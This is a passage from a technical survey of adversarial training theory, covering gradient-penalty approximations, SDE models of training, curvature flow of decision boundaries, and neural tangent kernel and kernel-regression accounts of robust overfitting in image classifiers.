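where $\lambda_\infty$ is the limit of the effective penalty. The convergence of $\rho$ is an assumption, which Sabelli supports with numerical experiments but does not prove.

As $\gamma$ tends to zero, $w_\infty$ approaches the true minimiser of the robust loss. With identity covariance, that minimiser equals $w^*$ for budgets up to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and zero for budgets of at least $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$. Between these values, it is a shrunken copy of $w^*$. At $\epsilon=1$, it is exactly half of $w^*$. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar threshold for a finite training set, below which raising the budget does not change the trained model.

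With a larger learning rate, noise keeps the residuals from vanishing, so a penalty remains even when the optimum has none. Solving Sabelli's fixed-point equation for $\epsilon=0.5$ in the simple case above gives these values:

| Learning rate $\gamma$ | Limiting ridge penalty | Limiting robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.204 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.138 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The ridge formula also leaves out the random deviation in each component. Each deviation vanishes as $d$ grows, but the total deviation does not. At $\gamma=0.5$, this total accounts for about 72% of the remaining clean loss, and the ridge penalty accounts for the rest.

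A learning rate that decreases during training can avoid this floor. Sabelli studies two idealised schedules. At each moment, the Polyak stepsize reduces the distance to the robust optimum as fast as possible, while exact line search reduces the robust loss as fast as possible. When the input variances are very unequal and most of the remaining error lies in low-variance directions, line search tends to take much smaller steps than the Polyak rule. A larger perturbation budget reduces this difference, because the effective ridge penalty makes the curvature more even across directions. Neither schedule is practical as it stands, because both require knowing the true weights and the data distribution.

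The dynamic theory covers only $\ell_2$ attacks because its equations track quadratic functions of the weights, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack introduces the $\ell_1$ norm, which is not quadratic. The theory also assumes an exact solution of the inner problem, so it cannot describe the errors of PGD or the onset of catastrophic overfitting. Streaming provides unlimited data, which rules out robust overfitting, so a dynamic theory of robust overfitting would need repeated passes over a finite training set.

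## Small-perturbation and small-step approximations

The inner maximisation has an exact solution for a linear model because the score is linear in the input. Although a neural network's score is not linear, any smooth loss is nearly linear over a small enough region, so a first-order expansion in the perturbation extends the closed-form attack to any differentiable model. The error grows with the perturbation budget. If the training step also shrinks, the updates approach the solution of a differential equation.

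### The gradient penalty

Write $v=\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by $v^\top\delta$, so the largest rise within the budget is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of $v$. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) proves the result as a lemma:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\epsilon\|v\|_*.$$

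Adversarial training thus becomes standard training plus a penalty on the input gradient. Under $\ell_2$ attacks the penalty is the gradient's length, and under $\ell_\infty$ attacks it is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. FGSM solves the linearised $\ell_\infty$ problem exactly, so its only error comes from treating the loss as linear.

Training against FGSM and training with the penalty also give the same parameter update to first order in $\epsilon$. At the perturbed input, with $\delta$ held constant, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is

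$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x,y)+\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top\delta\big)+O(\epsilon^2).$$

If no coordinate of $v$ is zero, a small change in $\theta$ does not change the sign of any coordinate, so the middle term is exactly $\epsilon\nabla_\theta\|v\|_1$. Holding the perturbation constant therefore introduces no error at this order, although it can point an update in the wrong direction when several perturbations tie.

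The explicit penalty is awkward to train with because computing its gradient means differentiating another gradient (double backpropagation). *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) interprets an input-gradient penalty as the regularisation that one-step adversarial training produces, and implements the penalty by modifying that training.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found experimentally that networks trained on adversarial examples very closely matched networks trained with the corresponding dual-norm penalty. Training on examples from a multi-step attack also gave very similar curves. The paper concludes that the vulnerability of these networks was largely first-order, which is good evidence for the first-order expansion at the budgets tested.

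The second-order term brings in the curvature of the loss. For an $\ell_2$ attack, let $u=v/\|v\|_2$ be the direction of steepest ascent and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. When $v\ne0$,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=L+\epsilon\|v\|_2+\tfrac12\epsilon^2u^\top Hu+O(\epsilon^3).$$

Curvature also turns the best perturbation slightly away from $u$, but this changes the value only at order $\epsilon^3$. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) expands the loss at the perturbation $\epsilon u$ in the same way and notes that the curvature term resembles the effect of training on inputs with Gaussian noise. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate adds $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}H$ to the average loss. The trace sums the curvature over all directions, and the first-order term averages to zero because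 noise is equally likely to move the input uphill or downhill.

For the earlier linear classifier with weights $(3,4)$, the $\ell_\infty$ attack raised the logistic loss from 0.127 to 0.241. The first-order expansion gives 0.210, and adding the second-order term gives 0.236.

### Where the expansion fails

Suppose that the loss changes by $t-2t^2$ when the input moves a distance $t$ along the attack direction, and that the budget is 0.5. The slope at $t=0$ is 1, so the first-order expansion predicts a rise of 0.5. But a single step of that length returns the loss to its starting value. The largest rise within the budget is 0.125, at $t=0.25$.

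Including the curvature corrects the predicted value at the end of the step from 0.5 to 0, but the attack must still search inside the ball to find the maximum. A multi-step attack does this search. With steps of 0.1, it climbs to $t=0.3$ and then oscillates between 0.2 and 0.3, and the rise is 0.12 at both points.

FGSM is exact if no coordinate of the input gradient changes sign anywhere in the $\ell_\infty$ ball, because the loss is then monotone in each coordinate and its maximum is at the corner that FGSM picks. In the example, the slope $1-4t$ changes sign at $t=0.25$, so the single step is exact for budgets up to 0.25, but the predicted value is poor well before that. At a budget of 0.25, the expansion gives a rise of 0.25, twice the true one.

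The penalty can also fail where FGSM is perfect. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, an example with margin 5 has a clean loss and slope of about 0.007 each. The penalty is therefore small, even when an adversary can reduce the margin by 5 and bring the example to the decision boundary.

| Case | Rise predicted by the expansion | Rise after one step | True maximum rise |
|---|---|---|---|
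| Change of $t-2t^2$, $\epsilon=0.5$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Logistic loss, margin 5 reduced to 0 | 0.033 | 0.686 | 0.686 |

*L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) quotes an objection from earlier work that limiting sensitivity to infinitesimal perturbations constrains a model only very near its training examples. The second row makes this objection precise. The expansion requires the change in the model's *score* to be small, and a small change in the input does not guarantee that.

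Over a long training run, the approximation error can alter the solution. For a linear model with exponential loss and clean loss $L_0$, the expansion replaces the exact robust loss $e^{\epsilon\|w\|_*}L_0(w)$ with $(1+\epsilon\|w\|_*)L_0(w)$. On separable data, as the weights grow along a separating direction, $L_0$ decays exponentially while the factor $1+\epsilon\|w\|_*$ grows only linearly. The approximate loss can therefore approach zero for any $\epsilon$, whereas Li and colleagues showed that the exact loss cannot once $\epsilon$ exceeds the largest margin. However small $\epsilon$ is, the expansion eventually fails if $\|w\|_*$ keeps growing.

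Single-step training can fail in a different way. Suppose the loss changes by $at(1-t/\epsilon)$ along the attack direction. The step ends at $t=\epsilon$, where the rise is zero for every $a$, but the maximum rise along the way is $a\epsilon/4$. Training only on the endpoint therefore does not discourage a large $a$, whereas a gradient penalty would add $a\epsilon$ to the objective. This is one possible cause of catastrophic overfitting, and experiments on image classifiers can test whether it occurs in trained networks.

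How small a budget must be for a linearisation to work on a network has to be found by experiment. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) computes small adversarial examples from a linearisation built from the trained weights, and uses it to train without searching over perturbations. The regulariser takes about as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps per epoch. The resulting models match training with three PGD steps up to a relative $\ell_2$ budget of 0.02, and training with 40 steps up to 0.012. They fall behind at larger budgets, as expected of a local expansion. The usual CIFAR-10 budget, a shift of 8 pixel levels, is about 6% of the value of a pixel at half brightness. The comparison is rough because the datasets and attack norms differ, but it suggests that standard budgets are too large for this linearisation to be enough.

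### A differential equation for the updates

The gradient penalty describes the objective but not the noise and finite steps that stochastic gradient descent adds. *Adversarial Training for Gradient Descent* (Gu, Guo and Li, 2021) derives a stochastic differential equation (SDE) that includes all three.

At each update, their algorithm draws a batch of $B$ examples and starts from $\delta=0$. It takes $K$ ascent steps with learning rate $\eta$, using the average gradient over the batch, and then one descent step on $\theta$ with the same $\eta$. After $K$ steps the perturbation is

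$$\delta_K=K\eta\,\bar v_B+O(\eta^2),$$

where $\bar v_B$ is the average of $v$ over the batch. Substituting this into the descent step and averaging over random batches gives the expected update. In a slightly rearranged form it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_1-\theta_0]=-\eta\nabla\Big(\bar L+\tfrac{K\eta}{2}P\Big)+O(\eta^3),$$

$$P=\mathbb{E}\|\bar v_B\|_2^2=\|\mathbb{E}v\|_2^2+\tfrac1B\big(\mathbb{E}\|v\|_2^2-\|\mathbb{E}v\|_2^2\big),$$

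with $\bar L$ the expected clean loss. The covariance of the update is $\eta^2\Sigma/B$ to leading order, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the parameter gradient over single examples.

The next step is to find a continuous process whose change over a time $\eta$ has the same first two moments. Up to terms too small to affect the error bound, it is

$$d\Theta_t=-\nabla\Big(\bar L+\tfrac{K\eta}{2}P+\tfrac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla\bar L\|_2^2\Big)dt+\sqrt{\tfrac{\eta}{B}}\,\Sigma^{1/2}dW_t,$$

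where $W_t$ is Brownian motion. The last term of the drift is also there without an adversary. It corrects for the fact that gradient descent moves in straight steps while a continuous path bends. Setting $K=0$ recovers the known equation for ordinary SGD, so the adversary's whole contribution is the penalty $P$. Gu and colleagues split it into two parts, of which the one multiplied by $K\eta/(2B)$ contains $\mathbb{E}\|v\|_2^2$, the average squared sensitivity of the loss to its input. They see in it the reason why adversarial training produces robust models.

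A single training run and a single path of the SDE will not coincide, because the first depends on random batches and the second on an independent Brownian motion. The theorem therefore compares averages. For any test function $f$ that is smooth enough and whose derivatives grow at most polynomially, and for a fixed training time $T$,

$$\max_{t\le T/\eta}\big|\mathbb{E}f(\theta_t)-\mathbb{E}f(\Theta_{t\eta})\big|\le C\eta^2.$$

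The adversarial term has size $\eta$, so ordinary gradient flow with no adversary would come within order $\eta$ of these averages. An error of order $\eta^2$ is therefore needed to show that the equation captures the adversary's effect.

Gu and colleagues checked the order of the error in $\eta$ on a quadratic loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^\top M(\theta-x)$, minus a constant, with Gaussian data, where they could solve the SDE explicitly. In ten dimensions, with $B=20$ and $K=5$, they averaged 100,000 training runs and plotted the error against $\eta$ on logarithmic axes. The slope was 2.081, close to the predicted 2.

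In this model the adversary speeds up training because pushing the data away from $\theta$ strengthens the pull on $\theta$. The component along an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays at rate $\lambda+(K+\tfrac12)\eta\lambda^2$. With $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, five attack steps raise the rate from 1.005 to 1.055.

However, the measured slope confirms only the penalty's term in $\|\mathbb{E}v\|_2^2$. It does not test the variance term, $\mathbb{E}\|v\|_2^2-\|\mathbb{E}v\|_2^2$, which Gu and colleagues use to explain robustness. Here $v=M(x-\theta)$, so the variance term equals $\mathrm{tr}(M^2)$, which does not depend on $\theta$ and contributes nothing to the drift.

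Their logistic-regression experiment does involve that term. On random two-class Gaussian data in five dimensions, with $B=10$ and $\eta=0.005$, ordinary SGD first lowered $\mathbb{E}\|v\|_2^2$ and then raised it. Adversarial training kept it lower, and more attack steps lowered it further. Average test accuracy was 84% for SGD and 78% for adversarial training with $K=10$. The direction is as predicted, but the six-point loss of accuracy is surprising because the penalty's coefficients at $K=10$ are only 0.025 on $\|\mathbb{E}v\|_2^2$ and 0.0025 on the variance part. The paper does not plot the SDE's prediction beside the measured curves or report accuracy under attack.

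### What the equation leaves out

The equation describes a different adversary from the one in full adversarial training. The largest difference is that every example in a batch receives the same perturbation. In both the 2021 version and the 2023 revision, the paper states its min-max problem with a separate $\delta_i$ for each example, but the algorithm it analyses updates a single $\delta$.

For a classifier, sharing one perturbation across the batch removes most of the attack. The input gradients of a linear model point in opposite directions for the two classes, so the gradients average to zero if the classes are balanced and symmetric. Then $\mathbb{E}v=0$ and $P=\mathbb{E}\|v\|_2^2/B$, so the penalty vanishes as the batch grows. If each example instead has its own perturbation that increases its own loss, the same calculation gives $P=\mathbb{E}\|v\|_2^2$ for any batch size. With 128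 examples in a batch, the shared version therefore understates the penalty for symmetric classes by a factor of 128. The published equation does not describe per-example PGD, although it is easy to correct.

The perturbation also shrinks with the learning rate, because its size is proportional to $K\eta$. With $K$ fixed, it vanishes in the theorem's limit of $\eta \to 0$, whereas in practice the budget stays the same when the learning rate falls. Keeping the perturbation's size fixed would require $K$ to grow like $1/\eta$, but the expansion discards terms that are small only when $K\eta$ is small. Sabelli's high-dimensional equation keeps the budget fixed and lets the dimension grow instead, but it requires an exact attack.

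Then there is the budget itself. Gu and colleagues replace the hard limit on $\delta$ with a penalty $\lambda R(\delta)$ whose gradient is zero at $\delta=0$. An attack that starts there and moves only a distance of order $\eta$ barely encounters this penalty, and $\lambda$ drops out of the equation altogether. What is left behaves like an adversary with a quadratic cost, since

$$\tfrac{K\eta}{2}\|v\|_2^2=\max_\delta\Big(v^\top\delta-\tfrac{1}{2K\eta}\|\delta\|_2^2\Big).$$

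A hard $\ell_2$ constraint gives the penalty $\epsilon\|v\|_2$ instead. Squaring the gradient norm puts more of the penalty on examples with steep losses and less on confident examples, which the unsquared penalty already underweights.

A portfolio selection test supports the claim that only the product of $K$ and the inner learning rate matters. Gu and colleagues simulated ten assets and varied $K$ from 1 to 256 while holding the product at 0.2, 0.02 or 0.002. For each value of the product, the average portfolio weights stayed similar as $K$ changed. But this algorithm perturbs each sample separately and uses a loss with a kink, so the theorem does not cover it.

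The theorem's smoothness conditions exclude ReLU networks and even some smooth networks. The theorem requires the drift to be Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at most in proportion to the change in $\theta$. Gu and colleagues say that a network with smooth enough activations and loss satisfies this condition, but the network $f(x)=abx$, with two weights, no activation function and squared loss, does not, because its loss gradient grows like the cube of the weights. The result might still hold for a run whose weights stay bounded, but the theorem as stated assumes the condition for all values of $\theta$.

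Finally, the bound holds over a fixed time, and its constant $C$ may grow with that time. Another theorem shows that the SDE converges exponentially fast to a stationary distribution, but it assumes gradient noise in every direction of parameter space. A network with more parameters than training examples cannot satisfy this assumption, because the gradients of $n$ examples span at most $n$ directions. Neither result covers the late phase of training, when robust overfitting appears.

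### The decision boundary as the budget vanishes

The gradient penalty needs a differentiable loss, but the small-budget limit also has a meaning for the error rate itself. Consider two classes and let $A$ be the region in which the classifier predicts label 1. Write $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ for the densities of the two classes, weighted by their proportions, and $\rho$ for their sum. The adversary can flip a correctly classified point only if it lies within $\epsilon$ of the boundary of $A$. On one side this is a strip of label-0 points and on the other a strip of label-1 points, each of width $\epsilon$. For small budgets,

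$$\text{robust error}\approx\text{clean error}+\epsilon\int_{\partial A}\rho\,dS.$$

The integral is the length of the decision boundary (its area, in higher dimensions), weighted by the data density at each point. This length has the role that the size of the input gradient had before. The exact version holds for every $\epsilon$ and replaces the integral with a nonlocal perimeter computed from the strips.

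How does the best boundary move as $\epsilon$ rises from zero? It starts at the Bayes classifier, which minimises the clean error, and shifts wherever that reduces the weighted length. Let $\nu$ be the unit normal pointing into $A$ and $\kappa$ the mean curvature, positive when $A$ is a ball. Moving a piece of boundary inwards by a small distance $s$ shortens the weighted length by $\rho Vs$ per unit of boundary, where

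$$V=\kappa-\nabla\log\rho\cdot\nu.$$

Shifting the decision boundary a distance $s$ from the Bayes boundary raises the clean error by $\tfrac12cs^2$, where $c$ is the rate at which $\rho_1-\rho_0$ grows with distance from the Bayes boundary. Balancing this increase against the benefit of the shift gives $s=\epsilon\rho V/c$.

For small $\epsilon$, this agrees with the exact result of Dobriban and colleagues for imbalanced Gaussian classes. In one dimension, with means $\pm1$ and unit variance, the robust threshold is exactly $1/(1-\epsilon)$ times the clean one, while the formula gives a factor of $1+\epsilon$. The exact and approximate factors are 1.11 and 1.10 at $\epsilon=0.1$, and 2 and 1.5 at $\epsilon=0.5$.

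Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, extended this picture beyond a single small shift. They study a sequence of regions $A_0,A_1,\dots$ that starts at the Bayes classifier. Each round minimises

$$\int|\mathbf 1_A-\mathbf 1_{A_k}|\,\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\partial A_k)}{\epsilon}\,\rho\,dx+\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A),$$

where $\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon$ is the nonlocal perimeter. The first term charges the new classifier for disagreeing with the previous one, and charges more for points far from the previous boundary. Moving the boundary by $s$ costs $\rho s^2/(2\epsilon)$ and saves $\rho Vs$, so the best move is $s=\epsilon V$. If each round counts as a time $\epsilon$, the boundary travels with velocity $V$.

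The result depends on the factor $\mathrm{dist}$, which is not part of standard adversarial training. Without it, the penalty for a small move would be proportional to $s/\epsilon$, so for small $\epsilon$ the penalty would exceed the benefit and the boundary would never leave its starting position.

Motion with velocity $V$ is a weighted mean curvature flow. The main theorem is that as $\epsilon$ tends to zero, with round $k$ placed at time $k\epsilon$, the regions converge to this flow until its first singularity. A singularity can be an island of one class vanishing, a narrow neck pinching off, or the boundary reaching the edge of the domain. The theorem assumes a bounded convex domain, continuously differentiable class densities, a total density bounded above and away from zero, and a Bayes region with a twice-differentiable boundary that does not touch the domain's edge. Where a round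 has several minimisers, the proof selects one by a rule.

Under this flow, bends in the decision boundary straighten and small islands disappear first. If the total density is uniform in the plane, a disc of radius $r_0$ has radius $\sqrt{r_0^2-2t}$ at time $t$, so a disc of radius 1 lasts until $t=0.5$ and one of radius 0.2 only until $t=0.02$. The density term moves the boundary towards regions with little data. Bungert and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may work because it locally shortens the decision boundary in this way.

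Time in this flow is the sum of the perturbation budgets of successive rounds, not training time. Each round is a complete optimisation over all measurable regions, with known densities and no network or gradient steps. The flow therefore describes how final classifiers change as the adversary gets stronger, and it gives no information about the path of SGD.

The repeated rounds also differ from adversarial training in using the true labels only for the first classifier. Each later round compares the new region with the previous one, and in the limit the velocity depends only on the total density $\rho$. An island that the data strongly support therefore shrinks as fast as a spurious one with the same shape and total density. The factor $1/c$ prevents this in the original problem, because a sharp change between classes makes $c$ large and keeps the boundary near its Bayes position.

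## Theories of adversarially trained networks: linearised and feature-learning models

The expansions in the last section treat the loss as linear in the input. Theorists can instead treat a network as linear in its *parameters*. This approximation is accurate when the network is very wide, and it makes the whole course of training solvable, but the linearised network only reweights the features its random initial weights compute and never learns new ones. Feature-learning theories let the features change, but they rely on artificial data. Both kinds of theory explain robust overfitting, but they differ on what the network becomes.

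### The neural tangent kernel

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, $f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_s a_s\sigma(w_s^\top x)$. If gradient descent moves every weight vector $w_s$ by about $1/\sqrt m$, each unit's contribution changes by about $1/m$, and the $m$ changes together shift the output by about 1. That is enough to fit the labels, yet no single unit has moved noticeably. Researchers call this lazy training. Throughout it, the network stays close to its first-order expansion around the initial parameters,

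$$f_t(x)\approx f_0(x)+\nabla_\theta f_0(x)^\top(\theta_t-\theta_0).$$

Let $r$ be the vector of residuals $f_t(x_i)-y_i$ on the training set. Under squared loss and gradient flow (gradient descent with vanishingly small steps), the residuals of the linearised network obey

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\Theta r,\qquad \Theta_{ij}=\nabla_\theta f_0(x_i)^\top\nabla_\theta f_0(x_j).$$

The matrix $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two examples is large when a parameter change that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that as the layers widen, the kernel approaches a non-random limit and stops changing during training. The residual along an eigenvector of $\Theta$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ then decays like $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the same kernel gives the prediction at any new input.

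### The kernel under attack

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, extended this theory to adversarial training of fully connected networks of any depth. They removed the hard limit on the perturbation because it is awkward to handle in continuous time. Their attack starts at the clean input $x_i$ and increases the loss by gradient flow for a fixed search time $S$. The speed of this flow, $\eta_i(t)$, sets the strength of the attack on example $i$ at training time $t$.

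In the linearised version, the adversary also uses the input gradient of the *initial* network at the clean input. For a network with one output, let $\kappa_i$ be the squared length of that gradient. Climbing a squared loss along a fixed gradient makes the residual grow exponentially, so by the end of the search the attack has multiplied $r_i$ by

$$g_i(t)=e^{\kappa_i\eta_i(t)S}.$$

Training under attack therefore follows $dr/dt=-\Theta G(t)r$, where $G$ is the diagonal matrix of these factors. All the adversary does is make the network fit some examples faster than others. Fu and Wang's solution for the prediction at any input $x$ is

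$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta\,\Xi(t)}\big)\big(f_0(X)-y\big),\qquad \Xi(t)=\int_0^tG(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $X$ stands for the clean training inputs. Setting $\Xi(t)=tI$ recovers clean training. The formula is exact if the attack factors are constant or all change in proportion. Otherwise the matrices $\Theta G$ at different times do not commute, and the exponential of their integral is not in general the solution.

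Under the main theorem, the outputs of the real network and the linearised one converge as the layers widen, over any fixed stretch of training. The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, a smooth loss, attack strengths that vary smoothly with time, and loss gradients whose accumulated size stays bounded both in training and in the search for adversarial perturbations. The limit also sends the input dimension to infinity, which makes a perturbation of bounded length negligible relative to the input, although it can still change the output. The kernel in the formula therefore involves only clean inputs.

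### Why the effect of the attack fades

As training continues, $\Xi(t)$ grows without limit and the exponential in the solution vanishes, leaving the formula for clean training at infinite time. Fu and Wang call this AT degeneration and believe it is the main cause of robust overfitting. In their account, the adversary influences the network only by making it fit different examples at different rates, and this influence disappears once the network has fitted them all. Early stopping helps because it halts training before that happens.

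An example with two training points shows this. The labels are 1 and −1, the network's outputs start at zero, and the kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. The attack multiplies the first point's residual by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. At time 1 the outputs are 0.88 and −0.27, compared with 0.39 and −0.39 in clean training. By time 10 both networks' outputs are within 0.01 of the labels, and the two networks make nearly the same predictions on all other inputs.

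Fu and Wang derive the degeneration for small perturbations and suggest that it may not occur for large ones, but their dynamics appear to imply that it does. $V=r^\top\Theta^{-1}r$ falls at the rate $2r^\top Gr$, and every attack factor is at least 1, so $V$ decays at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda_{\min}t}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel $\Theta$. A stronger attack only speeds up the decay. The argument also holds when the attack factors do not commute.

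Part of the fading comes from the attack itself and may not carry over to full adversarial training. Once the network fits an example exactly, the gradient of the squared loss is zero, so an adversary that starts at the clean input cannot move. PGD avoids this problem because it normally starts from a random point. One could restore a fixed budget $\epsilon$ by setting $g_i=1+\epsilon\sqrt{\kappa_i}/|r_i|$. The perturbation then has length exactly $\epsilon$, and the attacked residual is $|r_i|+\epsilon\sqrt{\kappa_i}$, the exact value for a linear model. Even with this change, $V$ still decays and the network ends at the clean solution.

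The deeper reason is that the parameter update uses gradients at clean inputs. A real update uses the gradient at the perturbed input, and the difference between the two is the term that lowers the network's sensitivity. In the linearised model $\kappa_i$ is fixed at initialisation, so training cannot reduce it. Ribeiro and colleagues' analysis of overparameterised linear regression, which needs no such approximation, partly supports Fu and Wang's dynamics. Below the threshold they found, $\ell_2$ adversarial training does end where clean gradient descent from zero ends, but above it training gives up the exact fit, which Fu and Wang's dynamics cannot reproduce.

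The theory shows that any difference from clean training must be temporary. It does not prove that the uneven pace makes a network robust, so experiments must test whether the temporary difference is useful.

### Adv-NTK

Fu and Wang tested this with an algorithm called Adv-NTK, which optimises the matrix $\Xi$ directly. It starts from the closed-form prediction of an infinitely wide network and treats the diagonal of $\Xi$ as trainable, with one number per training example and class. It then attacks a separate validation set with PGD and adjusts these numbers by gradient descent to lower the squared loss on the attacked images. This is like choosing a separate stopping time for every training example.

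The CIFAR-10 experiments used 12,000 images, 10,000 to build the kernel and 2,000 for validation. The finite networks were trained on all 12,000 with ordinary PGD adversarial training for 20,000 iterations. The table gives robust accuracy against PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Architecture | Finite network, adversarial training | Infinite width, clean training | Infinite width, Adv-NTK |
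|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.9% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.6% | 1.3% | 26.8% |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.0% | 3.5% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 15.1% | 4.1% | 21.5% |

Adv-NTK clearly makes an infinitely wide network more robust than clean training does. Its wins over finite networks deserve less weight. The ten-layer networks scored exactly 10.0% in every repetition, which is the accuracy of a constant guess, so they had not trained at all. The table also reports the finite networks as they were at the end of training, after any robust overfitting. Fu and Wang report that Adv-NTK could not beat the best network from during adversarial training, and they suspect that nonlinearity provides additional robustness. On SVHN, a set of photographed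 house numbers, the three-layer convolutional network reached 57.1% at a budget of 4/255, against 22.8% for Adv-NTK.

These results show that uneven fitting can provide some robustness. They don't show that adversarial training passes through such a state, since Adv-NTK finds its matrix using attacked validation images. In the table, the five-layer fully connected network was still at 21% after 20,000 iterations, far above the 4.7% of its clean infinite-width counterpart. This is only weak evidence against full degeneration, because the theory allows degeneration to be slow.

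### Kernel regression that flattens every training point

A different kernel calculation keeps the term that Fu and Wang's limit removes. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, let $f$ range over a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions built from a kernel whose norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ is a measure of roughness. Their estimator minimises

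$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big(y_i-f(x_i+\delta)\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2.$$

The adversary here is exact and has a hard budget, but the analysis lets $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero together, so only the first-order effect of the attack matters. Zhang and Li describe the minimiser rather than the training path, and regularisation stands in for early stopping.

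In this limit the solution is the ordinary kernel fit $\hat f$ plus a correction $h$. The correction is zero at every training input, so it leaves the fitted values alone, and it minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla\hat f(x_i)+\nabla h(x_i)\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{\epsilon^2}\|h\|_{\mathcal H}^2.$$

When $\lambda$ is much larger than $\epsilon^2$, the correction is penalised too heavily and the estimator is nearly the standard one. When $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\epsilon^2$, the correction cancels the gradient at every training input, making the function flat there. (The paper prints the correction with the opposite sign and swaps two of its limiting cases. The version here matches the paper's geometric description of the solution.)

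A function that is flat at each training point has to rise and fall entirely between those points. Suppose neighbouring inputs one unit apart have labels 0 and 1. A straight line between them has slope 1, while the smoothest curve that is flat at both ends, $3t^2-2t^3$, has slope 1.5 in the middle. The training points are safe from small attacks, but a new input is likely to fall where the curve is steeper than the straight line.

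Zhang and Li analyse specific scenarios in which adversarial training without suitable regularisation has a larger generalisation error and a larger maximum slope than standard kernel regression. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, both are smaller. If training for time $t$ acts like a ridge penalty of order $1/t$, the harmful phase should begin at a time of order $1/\epsilon^2$, so training with a larger budget should overfit sooner. This prediction is an extrapolation, because the theorem concerns minimisers in the small-budget limit.

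Although the two theories use similar kernels, Fu and Wang's predicts that the network returns to the clean solution, while Zhang and Li's predicts that it moves away from it, towards a solution that protects the training points but does worse on inputs between them.

### How little robustness lazy networks allow

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that a broad class of lazy networks cannot be robust. They took the two-layer ReLU network above, with Gaussian initial weights, fixed output signs and inputs of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and considered every network whose weight vectors all lie within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of their initial values. For any data distribution on the unit sphere, with high probability over the initialisation, all of these networks have a robust error of at least 0.9 under $\ell_2$ attacks of size about $1/\sqrt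 d$, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds for any training method, including adversarial training, as long as the weights stay in this region.

The proof compares three sizes:

- The output $f(x)$ is of order 1.
- Its input gradient has length at least $\sqrt d/4$.
- The gradient changes by much less than $\sqrt d$ when the input moves by $1/\sqrt d$.

A single step of length proportional to $1/\sqrt d$ against the gradient therefore changes the sign of the output. The gradient is large at random initialisation and stays large during lazy training, because only about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ hidden units can change their on-off state on a given input while the weights remain in the region.

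Gao and colleagues showed in 2019 that adversarial training in this regime reaches a robust training loss close to the best available, assuming that a robust lazy network exists. Wang and colleagues point out that their own theorem, although it applies to a different setting, suggests this assumption may be false.

The theorem also seems to conflict with Adv-NTK, but its width conditions allow both results to hold. It applies only when the width $m$ is between roughly $d^{2.4}$ and $e^{d^{0.24}}$, so it does not cover infinitely wide networks. With every constant set to 1, no width meets both conditions until $d$ reaches about 3 million. The theorem therefore describes a trend in very high dimensions, and the evidence that it is relevant to ordinary networks comes from experiments.

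In those experiments, Wang and colleagues used PGD adversarial training to teach networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, projecting the weights back into the allowed region after each update. With 1,000 hidden units and $C_0=10$, robust accuracy dropped sharply once the perturbation budget passed about $5/\sqrt d$, and fell to zero at slightly larger budgets. For comparison, the usual CIFAR-10 budget is roughly $3.5/\sqrt d$ times the length of a typical image.

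They then fixed the budget at 0.2 with 784 input dimensions and enlarged the region in which the weights could move. Robust accuracy jumped from 0 to 100% when the weights could move slightly more than $25/\sqrt m$. With 1,000 units that distance is 0.79, less than 3% of the initial weight vectors' length of 28. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. But the theorem allows $C_0$ to be any constant, so a network with $C_0 = 25$ may still be in the lazy regime. The jump may only show that the budget needed to fool the network grows with $C_0$.

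### Feature purification

Lazy networks may fail because their features are fixed. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) analysed a two-layer ReLU network that learns its features. Their inputs have the form $x=Mz+\xi$, where the columns of $M$ are $d$ orthogonal features, $z$ is a random vector with about $k$ nonzero entries, and $\xi$ is noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of $z$, with weights of similar magnitude.

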